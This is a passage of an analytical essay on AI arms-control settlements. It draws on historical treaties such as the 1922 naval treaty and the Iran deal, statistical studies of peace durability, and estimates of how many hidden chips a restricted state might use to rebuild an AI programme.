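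Libya's case is a less clear warning against disarmament than it looks. Libya had never got an enrichment plant working, and many of the components were still in crates. If Gaddafi had refused to disarm, he might have faced more sanctions or an earlier attack, and he might still have had no bomb by 2011. The intervention that year also followed a violent crackdown that nobody could have foreseen in 2003.

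A government deciding whether to disarm cares about how the leading state will behave in a later crisis, perhaps under different politicians. A rival giving up its AI programme could reasonably ask whether the leading state would support a rebellion against it once the programme was gone. A promise not to do so would be hard to believe, and a decent government might not want to make that promise to a brutal regime.

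### Iran's agreement and the American exit

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It mostly covered enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, power stations typically use 3–5%, and a bomb normally needs about 90%.

The table compares Iran's position at three points. In nuclear policy, "breakout time" means the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This is narrower than the sense of "breakout" as a decision to leave a settlement and race.

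| | Before the restrictions | Under the 2015 deal | By June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | About 20% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium held | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | About 9,000 kg |
| Estimated breakout time | 2–3 months | About a year | About a week |

The limits on enrichment and stocks were to last fifteen years. Iran also had to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, and to fill the core of its Arak reactor with concrete so that the reactor could not produce plutonium for weapons. Inspectors watched its enrichment plants continuously and could follow its uranium from the mine onwards. If Iran disputed a request to see a suspicious site, settling the dispute could take up to 24 days. In return, other countries lifted their sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, but UN sanctions could return without a vote that Russia or China might veto.

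The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the most important limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles, and that sanctions relief had given Iran money to support armed groups abroad. Days earlier, Israel had displayed stolen files showing that Iran had kept records of its past bomb research. The files strengthened the suspicion that Iran was waiting for the limits to end, but they did not show that Iran was exceeding them.

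Iran stayed within the limits for about another year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade. From mid-2019 it exceeded the limits step by step. It enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, shortly after sabotage damaged its plant at Natanz. It told the IAEA about these increases, so they were not covert rebuilding, and it repeatedly offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief. It also reduced inspectors' access.

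The 60% figure was more alarming than it may sound, because nearly all the unwanted atoms have gone by the time uranium reaches that level. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms in total for each atom of uranium-235. That total falls to 27 at 3.67% enrichment, fewer than two at 60%, and about 1.1 at 90%. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran's 60% stock could supply as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, though he added that this did not mean Iran had any.

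### Bombed sites and missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its duty to cooperate over undeclared material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

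The campaign also ended the almost daily inspections. A new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and an arrangement to restore access, signed in Cairo in September, lasted only weeks. European governments brought back UN sanctions that month, and in October Iran declared the 2015 deal over, partly in response, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In September the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes.

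By late 2026 nobody outside Iran could verify what it had. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not confirm the whereabouts of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Murphy and Götz (2026) reported for Reuters, in *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*, that the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station but none of the bombed sites.

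The agency said it could not rule out diversion, which is different from having found it. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published the report's text, stressed this distinction. Missing information can count heavily against a state, as it did against Iraq, even when war is partly why it is missing.

Iran presents its refusal as self-protection. In September it called normal inspections under continuing attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors who wanted to see the damaged sites were probably trying to measure how well American weapons had worked. This is the fear Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran might say the same if it were hiding a weapons programme, so the argument does not prove its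 innocence.

Grossi told reporters on 18 November that Iran now insisted on a wider political agreement before inspectors returned, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. He wanted technical steps to go ahead without waiting for that agreement. The United States wants Iran's highly enriched uranium removed or diluted, but Iran refuses to send any abroad. The day before the IAEA's November report, Trump said the United States did not need an agreement to end the war. No talks on new nuclear limits had begun by then.

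The bombing reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium but made it harder to know what Iran still had. A leader that bombed a rival's declared data centres could face the same problem.

### The five bargains side by side

| Bargain | Main terms | Verification | Moment of breach | Who broke faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Fixed tonnage ratio, with ships scrapped by the strongest navies too | Exchanged declarations; no inspectors | Cheating on ship sizes from the 1920s; Japan's notice in 1934 | Italy on ship sizes; Japan left lawfully, then raced |
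| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The same ban for every member | None beyond complaints to the Security Council | Biopreparat created in 1974 | Soviet Union |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Plutonium freeze for oil, new reactors and better relations | Inspectors at Yongbyon | Secret enrichment from the late 1990s; open collapse in 2002 | North Korea; the United States was late with its side |
| Libya, 2003 | Full surrender of nuclear and chemical programmes for normal relations | Removal of equipment and open sites | Hidden chemical munitions; Western intervention in 2011 | Libya in part; the intervention broke no written promise |
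| Iran, 2015 | Enrichment and stock limits for sanctions relief | Continuous monitoring of key plants | American exit in 2018; Iranian excesses from 2019 | The United States first, then Iran |

### A leader that leaves first

The Iranian case is the clearest evidence that a leader can destroy the value of complying. Iran kept to the deal's main limits while it was benefiting from the deal, and exceeded them after the United States took those benefits away.

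At the starting point of the earlier model, complying is worth 0 to the rival, and a 20% yearly chance of detection is just enough to deter a five-year project. If the leader restores most of its sanctions on a compliant rival, the value of complying might fall to −40. The rival would then rebuild if it had more than about a 7% chance of finishing undetected, and the leader would need a 42% yearly chance of detection to deter it.

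Iran kept complying for a year after the United States left the deal, which is evidence against a simple version of this lesson. It still had a reason to comply because it hoped for trade with Europe. That hope faded as European companies stayed away for fear of American penalties. A settlement with several sponsors could therefore survive the leading sponsor's departure for longer, provided that sponsor could not stop the others from delivering the benefits they promised.

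Libya after Gaddafi is a more surprising exception. The new government declared his hidden chemical weapons and let international inspectors supervise their destruction, although foreign powers had just helped overthrow the ruler who disarmed. The new ministers owed their positions to that intervention, so they saw it as a rescue, while Gaddafi's circle saw it as a betrayal. The same conduct by a leading power can therefore frighten a rival's rulers and reassure their opponents.

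Nor does a faithful leader guarantee a faithful rival. The United States had given up biological weapons before the Soviet Union created Biopreparat.

American presidents made the agreements with North Korea and Iran without submitting them to the Senate as treaties, which made it easier for their successors to leave. Senate approval would have helped only a little, since the United States has also withdrawn from arms control treaties that the Senate approved. A rival would be better protected by keeping some leverage under its own control, as North Korea did with its fuel rods, but keeping it would also shorten the time the rival needed to rebuild its programme.

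### Effort moves to what the limits leave out

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, and the navies then competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. They could also build as many submarines as they liked until 1930. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, Ernest May recalls the political scientist Hedley Bull's warning that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. Bull warned that limits on one kind of nuclear missile could similarly stimulate work on other weapons.

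The treaty also capped carrier tonnage, but it let navies convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan converted two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

Japan also looked for gaps in the definitions. Ships under 10,000 tons did not count as carriers, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to fall below that size. The 1930 treaty closed the gap. Japan then built the *Mogami* class as light cruisers with six-inch guns, which complied with the treaty, while preparing to convert them. It replaced the guns with eight-inch ones after the limits had lapsed.

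North Korea's move from plutonium to uranium enrichment was more dangerous because centrifuges can run inside an ordinary-looking building, which makes them harder to detect by satellite than a reactor. A cap on large AI training runs could similarly make AI development harder to detect if it pushed researchers towards more efficient algorithms and small clusters.

The Iranian deal shows that broader limits can help. It covered uranium and plutonium, and inspectors could monitor centrifuge production as well as the finished machines. No evidence has emerged that Iran pursued another secret route to the bomb while the limits were in force. That period was short, though, and Iran continued to develop missiles, which the deal did not cap.

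The treaty may also get too much credit for changing naval warfare. Aircraft were improving quickly, so navies would probably have built more carriers even without it. A limit also redirects effort only if a state still wants to compete. For much of the 1920s, Congress declined to build even the ships the treaty allowed. A restricted AI rival with little interest in military uses might also do less than its agreement allows, but a leader could hardly count on it.

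### Equal terms without inspection

Biopreparat shows that equal obligations cannot replace verification, yet under the naval treaty, which also had no inspectors, the three largest navies broadly kept to their battleship totals for more than a decade. A battleship took years to build in a dockyard that foreign attachés could watch, so a government could not expect to hide an extra one. Governments cheated more where the facts were harder to check. Italy built cruisers of over 11,000 tons and reported them as within the 10,000-ton limit, because observers could count ships more easily than weigh them.

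Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention also appear to have complied without inspection. Most had little interest in such weapons, so they were not tempted to build them even without inspectors. The danger comes from the few governments with the means and a motive to cheat, and an AI settlement would exist mainly to restrain such governments.

Inspectors in North Korea were watching Yongbyon while the enrichment work went on elsewhere. An inspection system has to cover the places where a state could cheat as well as the places it declares.

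A very large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, while small clusters and research on algorithms are closer to Biopreparat's laboratories, which were easier to hide. Two rivals might keep to an equal cap on their largest data centres for some years using only satellites and intelligence agencies to check compliance. They would have much less reason to trust an equal ban on research unless they had access to each other's laboratories and staff.

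## What statistical studies of peace settlements find

Ten historical settlements are too few to separate the effect of deep cuts from that of inspection or a new government. Political scientists try to separate such effects by comparing dozens of wars. They record how each war ended, what terms followed and whether fighting resumed, then estimate how each term changed the risk of renewed war. The studies below cover wars between states. Civil wars are a poorer guide because their opponents must usually share one government afterwards, while two AI powers would each keep their own.

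A common method is hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that war resumes in a given year if peace has lasted until then. In its simplest form,

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx),

where h₀(t) is the underlying risk in year t, x records whether the settlement contains a particular term, and β is that term's estimated effect. A negative β means the term lowers the risk. Small yearly differences add up. With a constant risk of 5% a year, peace has about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years, and a term that halves the risk raises this to 60%.

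### Defeats that end a government

The newest evidence comes from *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026), by Brian Crisher, a political scientist at the University of West Florida. He compares absolute defeats, in which the winner replaces the loser's government or the losing state disappears, with limited ones. Using statistical models, Crisher estimates that absolute defeat makes a state less likely to use force again and directs its later disputes away from the winner.

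Crisher attributes the first result to lost capacity, since a state with a new government and a broken army cannot fight for a while, so he expects the calm to be brief. He thinks the second result appears once the loser is ready to fight again, because the memory of a catastrophic defeat makes it less hostile to the old victor and more interested in new adversaries.

Whether peace weakens over time may depend on what kind of government the winner installs. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) examined every period of peace that followed a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer after wars that ended in foreign-imposed regime change. This effect weakened over time if the winner had installed a puppet, but not if it had installed a democracy.

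Whether regime change lowers the risk of war permanently or only for a time could make a large difference over a generation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk is normally 5% and that regime change cuts it to 1%. If the cut lasts, the chance of twenty years without war is 82%. If the risk returns to 5% after ten years, the chance is 54%.

The result for democracies probably depends on a small group of countries. The best-known examples, West Germany, Italy and Japan, all lost the same war and then became American allies against the Soviet Union, so they are hardly independent tests. These studies also count only wars between states, so a country that collapses into civil war can count as a success. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, for example, treats Afghanistan and Iraq as confirming the pattern, despite their other troubles,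 because neither still threatened its neighbours.

These findings support strict terms less than they first seem to, because Crisher, like Lo and his co-authors, measures what happened to the loser's government, not how many weapons it had to surrender. By Crisher's definition, Iraq's defeat in 1991 was limited despite the strict terms, because Saddam Hussein stayed in power. An AI settlement that closed a rival's laboratories but left its rulers in office would also count as limited.

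### Written terms and outside pressure

Virginia Page Fortna studied terms closer to those an AI agreement might contain. In *Scraps of Paper* (2003), she asked whether a ceasefire's terms help keep the peace or whether states sign stronger agreements when they already intend to stay at peace. Stronger agreements lasted longer even after her hazard analysis accounted for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and how strong each side was. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long peace lasted.

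Fortna argues that such measures work by making attack less attractive, reducing uncertainty about the other side's intentions and keeping accidents from escalating. A demilitarised zone, for example, puts distance between two armies, so an attacker loses the advantage of surprise and a stray patrol is less likely to start a battle. Concentrating AI chips in monitored sites might have a similar effect, and a joint commission would fill the gap that critics found in Plan A.

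Suzanne Werner put more weight on whether the two sides still want the deal. Her 1999 article *The Precarious Nature of Peace* compared three explanations for renewed conflict: unresolved issues, weak enforcement, and a wish to renegotiate. The third applies most directly to AI. A state that has grown stronger since it signed may expect better terms from a new contest, even if the original agreement settled every issue.

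Werner and Yuen (2005) tested part of this argument in *Making and Keeping Peace* and found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop fighting. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars whose battles had consistently gone the same way, because both sides could see what terms more fighting would produce. Werner and Yuen conclude that getting the terms right may matter more than the rewards and penalties attached to them.

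Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, collected every case of outside pressure in a sample of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefire breakdown and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no long-run effect. She argues that any pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the terms, but only the more crippling kinds make another war so harmful to the unhappy side that it would rather renegotiate. The economic result is hard to interpret on its own because most economic pressure coincided with diplomatic sanctions.

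Eric Min gathered daily records of battles and talks from 92 wars between 1823 and 2003, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Ukraine and Elsewhere, Is Third-Party Diplomacy Helpful in Ending Wars?* (2025). He found that talks that outsiders forced on the combatants tended to fail, and that the fighting afterwards often took a very different course. During the truce of 1948, for instance, Israel and the Arab states both secretly rearmed while a UN mediator travelled between their capitals. A rival that signs an AI settlement only to satisfy outsiders might also use the time to rebuild in secret.

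Governments competing in AI have no battles from which to learn who would win. They would have to judge from chip counts, published models and intelligence reports, and each might interpret these in its own favour. Even terms that matched the balance of power at signing would fit it less well each year if one programme kept growing. Werner's argument therefore supports a settlement whose limits the parties regularly revise over one that fixes today's ranking.

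### Decent treatment during a war

None of these studies tests whether generosity itself works. The closest is Tyson Belanger's *Fear, Hope, and War* (2014), a draft presented to Harvard's applied statistics workshop, though it is about winning wars rather than keeping the peace afterwards. Belanger argues that a state wins partly by making surrender bearable, because soldiers who expect decent treatment as prisoners give up sooner, and civilians who expect to be safe under a settlement have less reason to resist it. He measures such inducements by respect for the laws of war.

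Belanger's data cover 48 wars from 1899 to 1991, with 222 rows, one for each side of 111 pairings. In each of nine areas, such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons, each state has one score from 1 to 4 for how serious its violations were and another for how frequent they were. Belanger multiplies the two scores and squares the product, so the worst possible total across the nine areas is 9 × 16², or 2,304.

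Suppose a state's treatment of prisoners improves from many major violations, committed repeatedly (a score of 12² = 144), to some major violations, committed occasionally (6² = 36), while the enemy's conduct stays the same. The improvement is 108 points, or 4.7% of the scale. With the coefficient of 20.4 from Belanger's main model, the log odds of winning or drawing rise by 0.96, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. A state that began with a 65% chance of winning or drawing would then have an 83% chance. Belanger's own estimate for a change of this size is 18 percentage points, plus or minus three.

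One objection is that success may cause decency rather than result from it, because behaving well is easier for winners. Belanger tested this by checking when violations began. About 77% of first violations came before one side began winning every remaining battle, so impending defeat does not seem to explain most of them.

The estimates are less certain than their narrow margins of error suggest. The two world wars supply 92 of the 222 rows of data. Without them, a state's own conduct no longer has a statistically significant effect. A model comparing the two sides' conduct then predicts every outcome perfectly, which often means that a model has too many variables for a small sample.

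The result most relevant to settlements is also in the opposite direction. In all twelve of Belanger's tests, states did worse when they respected truces and armistices better than their enemies. He had only 71 observations, and none included a state that ignored its armistice completely. He suggests that some states may have kept a truce long enough to prepare a betrayal. A leader could learn from the paper that a decent offer weakens a rival's will to resist, but not that the rival will keep its promise after accepting.

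### Humiliation and later aggression

Critics of harsh settlements cite resentment more often than any other motive. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, who has tested this motive with data, argues in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) that Germany's reaction to its humiliation after the First World War was part of a wider pattern, in which humiliated states become more aggressive to restore their image in their own eyes and those of others.

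Barnhart (2021), in *The Consequences of Defeat*, compared recently defeated states with winners, states that had fought to a draw and states that had not been beaten. The defeated states were more likely to start disputes, both with the countries that had defeated them and with countries that had nothing to do with the original quarrel.

Her earlier study of territorial changes from 1816 to 2000 found that great powers rarely took direct revenge. Those that had been humiliated by losing territory were more likely to try to seize land later, particularly from third countries. According to a review for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, her theory is that humiliated states would prefer to strike back at whoever humiliated them, but turn on others when they are too weak to do so.

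Attacks on uninvolved countries are useful evidence for the resentment mechanism, though they don't prove it. A government that only wanted to undo a settlement, or feared the state that imposed it, would gain little by invading another country, but one that wanted to look strong again might gain a lot. A defeated state may also attack a weaker neighbour because it can win there, or because it wants land and resources to replace what it lost.

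Pickering's (2002) study of military interventions, *War-Weariness and Cumulative Effects*, gives another reason for caution. It found that states intervened more often as their war losses mounted, but also as they won successive wars. Humiliation cannot explain the second result, and some states may simply fight more than others, and so have more victories and more defeats. Barnhart addresses this possibility in *Supplementary Material for Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* with a within-country analysis, which compares a country with itself at different times.

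The timing of a humiliated state's response is also difficult to test. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XXIII 48*, a discussion of Barnhart's book, points out that such a state may not respond immediately, or against the country that humiliated it. The same contributor finds the book's themes in Russia's justification for invading Ukraine, which was that the West had exploited a great power's weakness. A theory that allows any delay and any target is hard to refute with a single case, and governments may use past humiliation to justify wars they want for other reasons. The statistics are therefore better evidence than any one leader's speeches.

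This work suggests that the leader in an AI settlement could misjudge how well the terms were working, because a resentful rival might leave the leader and its data centres alone and show its strength by coercing a smaller neighbour.

### Where the findings really conflict

Fortna's ceasefire terms, Crisher's absolute defeats and Barnhart's humiliations are different things, so their results can all be true at once.

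| Study | What it tests | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisher (2026) | Loss of the government or the whole state | Limited defeats | Later use of force |
| Lo and colleagues | Regime change imposed by the winner | Wars that ended without it | Length of peace |
| Fortna (2003) | Demilitarised zones, guarantees, peacekeepers, joint commissions | Weaker agreements | Length of peace |
| Werner and Yuen | Outside pressure; one-sided battles | No such pressure; mixed battles | Failure of the ceasefire |
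| Pechenkina | Diplomatic, economic or military pressure | Similar ceasefires without pressure | Length of peace |
| Barnhart (2021) | Defeat | Winners, draws and undefeated states | Starting disputes |

Crisher and Barnhart make different comparisons, so their findings on whether defeat makes a state more or less dangerous can seem to conflict. Barnhart compares defeated states with undefeated ones, while Crisher compares absolute defeat with limited defeat. Suppose the yearly chance of starting a conflict is 3% for an undefeated state, 6% after a limited defeat and 4% after an absolute one. Barnhart would find that defeat increases aggression, and Crisher would find that absolute defeat reduces it. If the real figures follow this pattern, the worst result for the victor is a limited defeat that leaves the loser in charge of its own recovery.

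Lo and his co-authors contradict Fortna. They expanded her data set, retested the strength of ceasefire agreements and found that it had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. They added the years from 1914 to 1945, when both world wars ended, so agreements may have mattered less then than in the period Fortna studied. Her result may also have been weaker than it looked. A leader choosing between inspection clauses should not treat either study as final.

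None of the findings in the table concerns compensation, an end date or a route back to equal standing, so the argument for generous terms still rests on theory and individual historical cases.

### Which losers receive harsh terms

The terms a winner imposes depend on the circumstances of the war. Crisher (2021), in *Territorial wars and absolute outcomes*, argues that a war is likely to end in regime change or the death of a state only when one side is far stronger and doubts that the other would keep a promise about disputed territory. A loser that weak might have kept the peace under any terms.

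An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Suppose 40 of 100 wars are lopsided and 60 are evenly matched. Losers fight again after 20% of the lopsided wars and 50% of the even ones, whatever terms they receive. Winners impose harsh terms after 30 of the lopsided wars but only six of the even ones.

| | Fought again after a lopsided war | Fought again after an even war | Total |
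|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh terms | 6 of 30 | 3 of 6 | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Milder terms | 2 of 10 | 27 of 54 | 29 of 64 (45%) |

Harsh terms appear to cut the risk by 20 percentage points even though they have no effect. A researcher would avoid this mistake by comparing lopsided wars only with other lopsided wars.

Selection can also hide a benefit of harsh terms. Reiter (2010) argues in *How Wars End* that states hold out for absolute victory when they fear that the enemy would break a peace deal. If so, victors impose harsh terms on the losers most likely to cheat, which makes the terms look less effective than they are. Strong ceasefires can look less effective for a similar reason, since Fortna found in *Peace Time* that states usually do the most to keep the peace after the wars most likely to restart.

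Researchers can adjust for some of this. Pechenkina matched each ceasefire reached under pressure with the most similar one reached without it, and her results held. But matching can adjust only for what a data set records, such as the length of the war or the size of the armies, and not for a private suspicion that led one winner to demand more than another.

Crisher (2021) expects that when two states are evenly matched, neither can impose an absolute outcome, and their disputes are likely to recur if they cannot trust each other's promises. Two leading AI powers would resemble such a pair. The evidence on crushing defeat therefore applies least to a settlement between evenly matched powers, which is the kind a leader would find hardest to negotiate.

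### A quiet rival may still be rebuilding

All these studies count wars, disputes, uses of force or broken ceasefires, so they do not measure covert rebuilding. A study of peace duration would show nothing unusual while Germany trained pilots at Lipetsk or the Soviet Union expanded Biopreparat. A secret programme can lengthen a recorded peace, because a government that is rebuilding has good reason to avoid a fight until it finishes.

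Research on military recovery would be more relevant. Barnhart's supplementary material includes an analysis of how capabilities recover, and Crisher (2025) lists an unpublished paper on how armed forces recover after defeat. But recovery is broader than cheating, because it includes open rearmament such as West Germany's in the 1950s.

A data set of secret programmes could include only the ones that somebody discovered. Suppose that 30% of restricted states cheat, with or without inspectors. If inspectors catch 80% of the cheats, and intelligence agencies without inspectors catch 20%, researchers will record violations by 24% of the inspected states and 6% of the others. Inspection would then appear to quadruple cheating, although both groups cheat at the same rate.

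## How fast and how secretly an AI programme could be rebuilt

People who study covert rebuilding in AI start from its physical inputs, because nobody can count the secret programmes that were never discovered. They estimate how many chips inspectors would miss, how long those chips would take to train a powerful model, and how likely someone is to notice the programme in the meantime.

### How many chips inspectors might miss

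A member of the MIRI team behind the draft agreement guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. The researcher stresses that nobody knows the number, but expects it to shrink over the years as hidden chips wear out and inspectors keep looking.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China trace 98.5% of AI chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, adds that the plan assumes untrackable compute will not be feasible for about ten years. The group's supplement on covert projects gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute (80% interval 0.1–1.4%) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group thinks a covert American project could probably divert a similar share, though it has studied that case less closely.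 The 0.5% estimate is compatible with tracing 98.5% of chips, because the untraced 1.5% would belong to many owners and one covert project could hardly gather it all.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, draws on actual cases. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

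Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and unreported smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. It is reassuring that the estimates are close, but two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the chips on the export-side list, and prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court.

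The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody has noticed. The researchers assumed that the known cases cover between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%, partly because investigators catch similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 chips in the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply two million.

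*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited press evidence that tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

The table puts these estimates on one scale. It assumes a world total of 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the figure that Epoch's 3% implies.

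| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher: chips that escape monitoring | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.3% |
| Plan A: chips that neither side can trace | 330,000 | 1.5% |
| Plan A: a covert Chinese project | 110,000 (22,000–310,000) | 0.5% (0.1–1.4%) |
| Epoch AI: chips smuggled into China | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 3% (1.3–7.3%) |

The owners of chips smuggled into China had little reason to hide them from their own government, because China does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States has restricted. Under a settlement, the government could order them to declare the chips. Smugglers also had to evade only the exporting side, whereas a settlement would oblige both governments to help enforce it. Epoch's figure is therefore a poor forecast of how many chips would stay hidden, but it does show that someone relying on sales records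 alone could place hundreds of thousands of chips in the wrong country.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion from ownership records. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Inspectors who know which company owns a chip may still not know where it is, since Epoch's survey of large data centres has located only about 15% of the chips.

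The same percentage of missing compute also means more chips as the world's stock grows, so an agreement signed earlier leaves fewer chips to find. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.5% would be a million chips, up from 110,000 in 2025. To be sure that no more than 10,000 were missing, inspectors would have had to account for 99.95% of the world's compute in 2025, and would need to account for 99.995% in the scenario's 2029.

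### How long a hidden cluster would need

The following example is only arithmetic. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, xAI trained its model Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose that a restricted rival wants to repeat a run of that size on hidden chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of that speed. With 500,000 chips, the time is

5 × 10^26 ÷ (500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

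The last column of the table shows the case where better algorithms have cut the necessary compute to a ninth, which would take two years if their efficiency tripled every year.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to repeat the run | Time after a ninefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 4.4 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 161 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 16 days |
| 500,000 | 29 days | 3 days |

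A rival with 500,000 hidden chips, the high end of the MIRI researcher's guess, could repeat the run before inspectors had organised a second visit, while one with 10,000, the low end, would need years.

The smaller project might do better to wait. If it starts after t years, and algorithms improve threefold a year without any effort on its part, it finishes after t + 4/3^t years. It finishes soonest by starting after about 16 months, when the run would end about 27 months from now, compared with 48 if it started immediately. A leader that sees no training activity in the first year should not conclude that the rival has given up.

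These times cover a single successful run. A real project would also need months to assemble the chips, prepare data, test its methods and recover from failures. A rival that had secretly kept a copy of its old model weights could skip the run and use the old model from the first day. But if inspectors could notice only the run itself, a short run would weaken deterrence. At the 20% yearly chance of detection used earlier, a 161-day run would go undetected about nine times in ten.

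Repeating the run would give the rival a model that was at the frontier in 2025. Suppose that the leader triples the compute of its largest runs every year (an invented rate) and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, the leader's largest run would be equivalent to 81 of the old ones. A rival with the same algorithms would need nine times the old compute to match it, which would take about 260 days with 500,000 chips and 36 years with 10,000. Without the new algorithms, it would need more than six years even with 500,000 chips, and the leader would have advanced further by then.

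If the settlement also stops the leader, and the leader's last model took as much computation to train as Grok 4, the rival with 500,000 chips could match that training run in 29 days. In a year it could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations, twelve times as many as Grok 4's training used. Far fewer hidden chips are therefore enough to undermine a settlement that limits both sides than one that limits only the rival.

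Plan A falls between these cases, because it lets both powers keep adding compute. In the scenario's covert-project branch, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal AI research uses roughly 100 million. The team argues that a project with so much less compute would progress slowly. Even so, one author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes or ends the deal at 20%, which amounts to about 2.2% a year over ten years. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

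Hidden chips also lose value over time. Developers have kept using previous generations of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years, according to IFP, an American think tank. A secret stockpile would lose much of its value within that time if the leader kept buying new chips. If the settlement stopped everyone from making better chips, the stockpile would lose value only as its chips broke.

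### How better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

The threefold yearly gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the estimate that MIRI's draft cites. The researchers compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months gives an eightfold gain in two years, close to the ninefold gain in the table. At the ends of the interval, the two-year gain would be about 3-fold or 28-fold, so the project with 10,000 chips could need from 52 to 441 days.

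Small projects might gain much less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work implies over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for models that use 10^16 operations. Many of the best innovations help only in large models. But 10^16 operations is only about 25 seconds of work for one H100. A cluster of 10,000 chips would do its main training at a scale where the larger gains apply, if it had the right algorithms.

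Whether the rival had these gains would depend partly on what research everyone else was allowed to do. The past rate of progress came from a large, well-funded industry. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) informally estimates that if governments criminalised this research, the effort devoted to it would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a ninefold gain would take at least twenty years instead of two. It would probably slow less, since the most determined researchers might be the ones who carried on.

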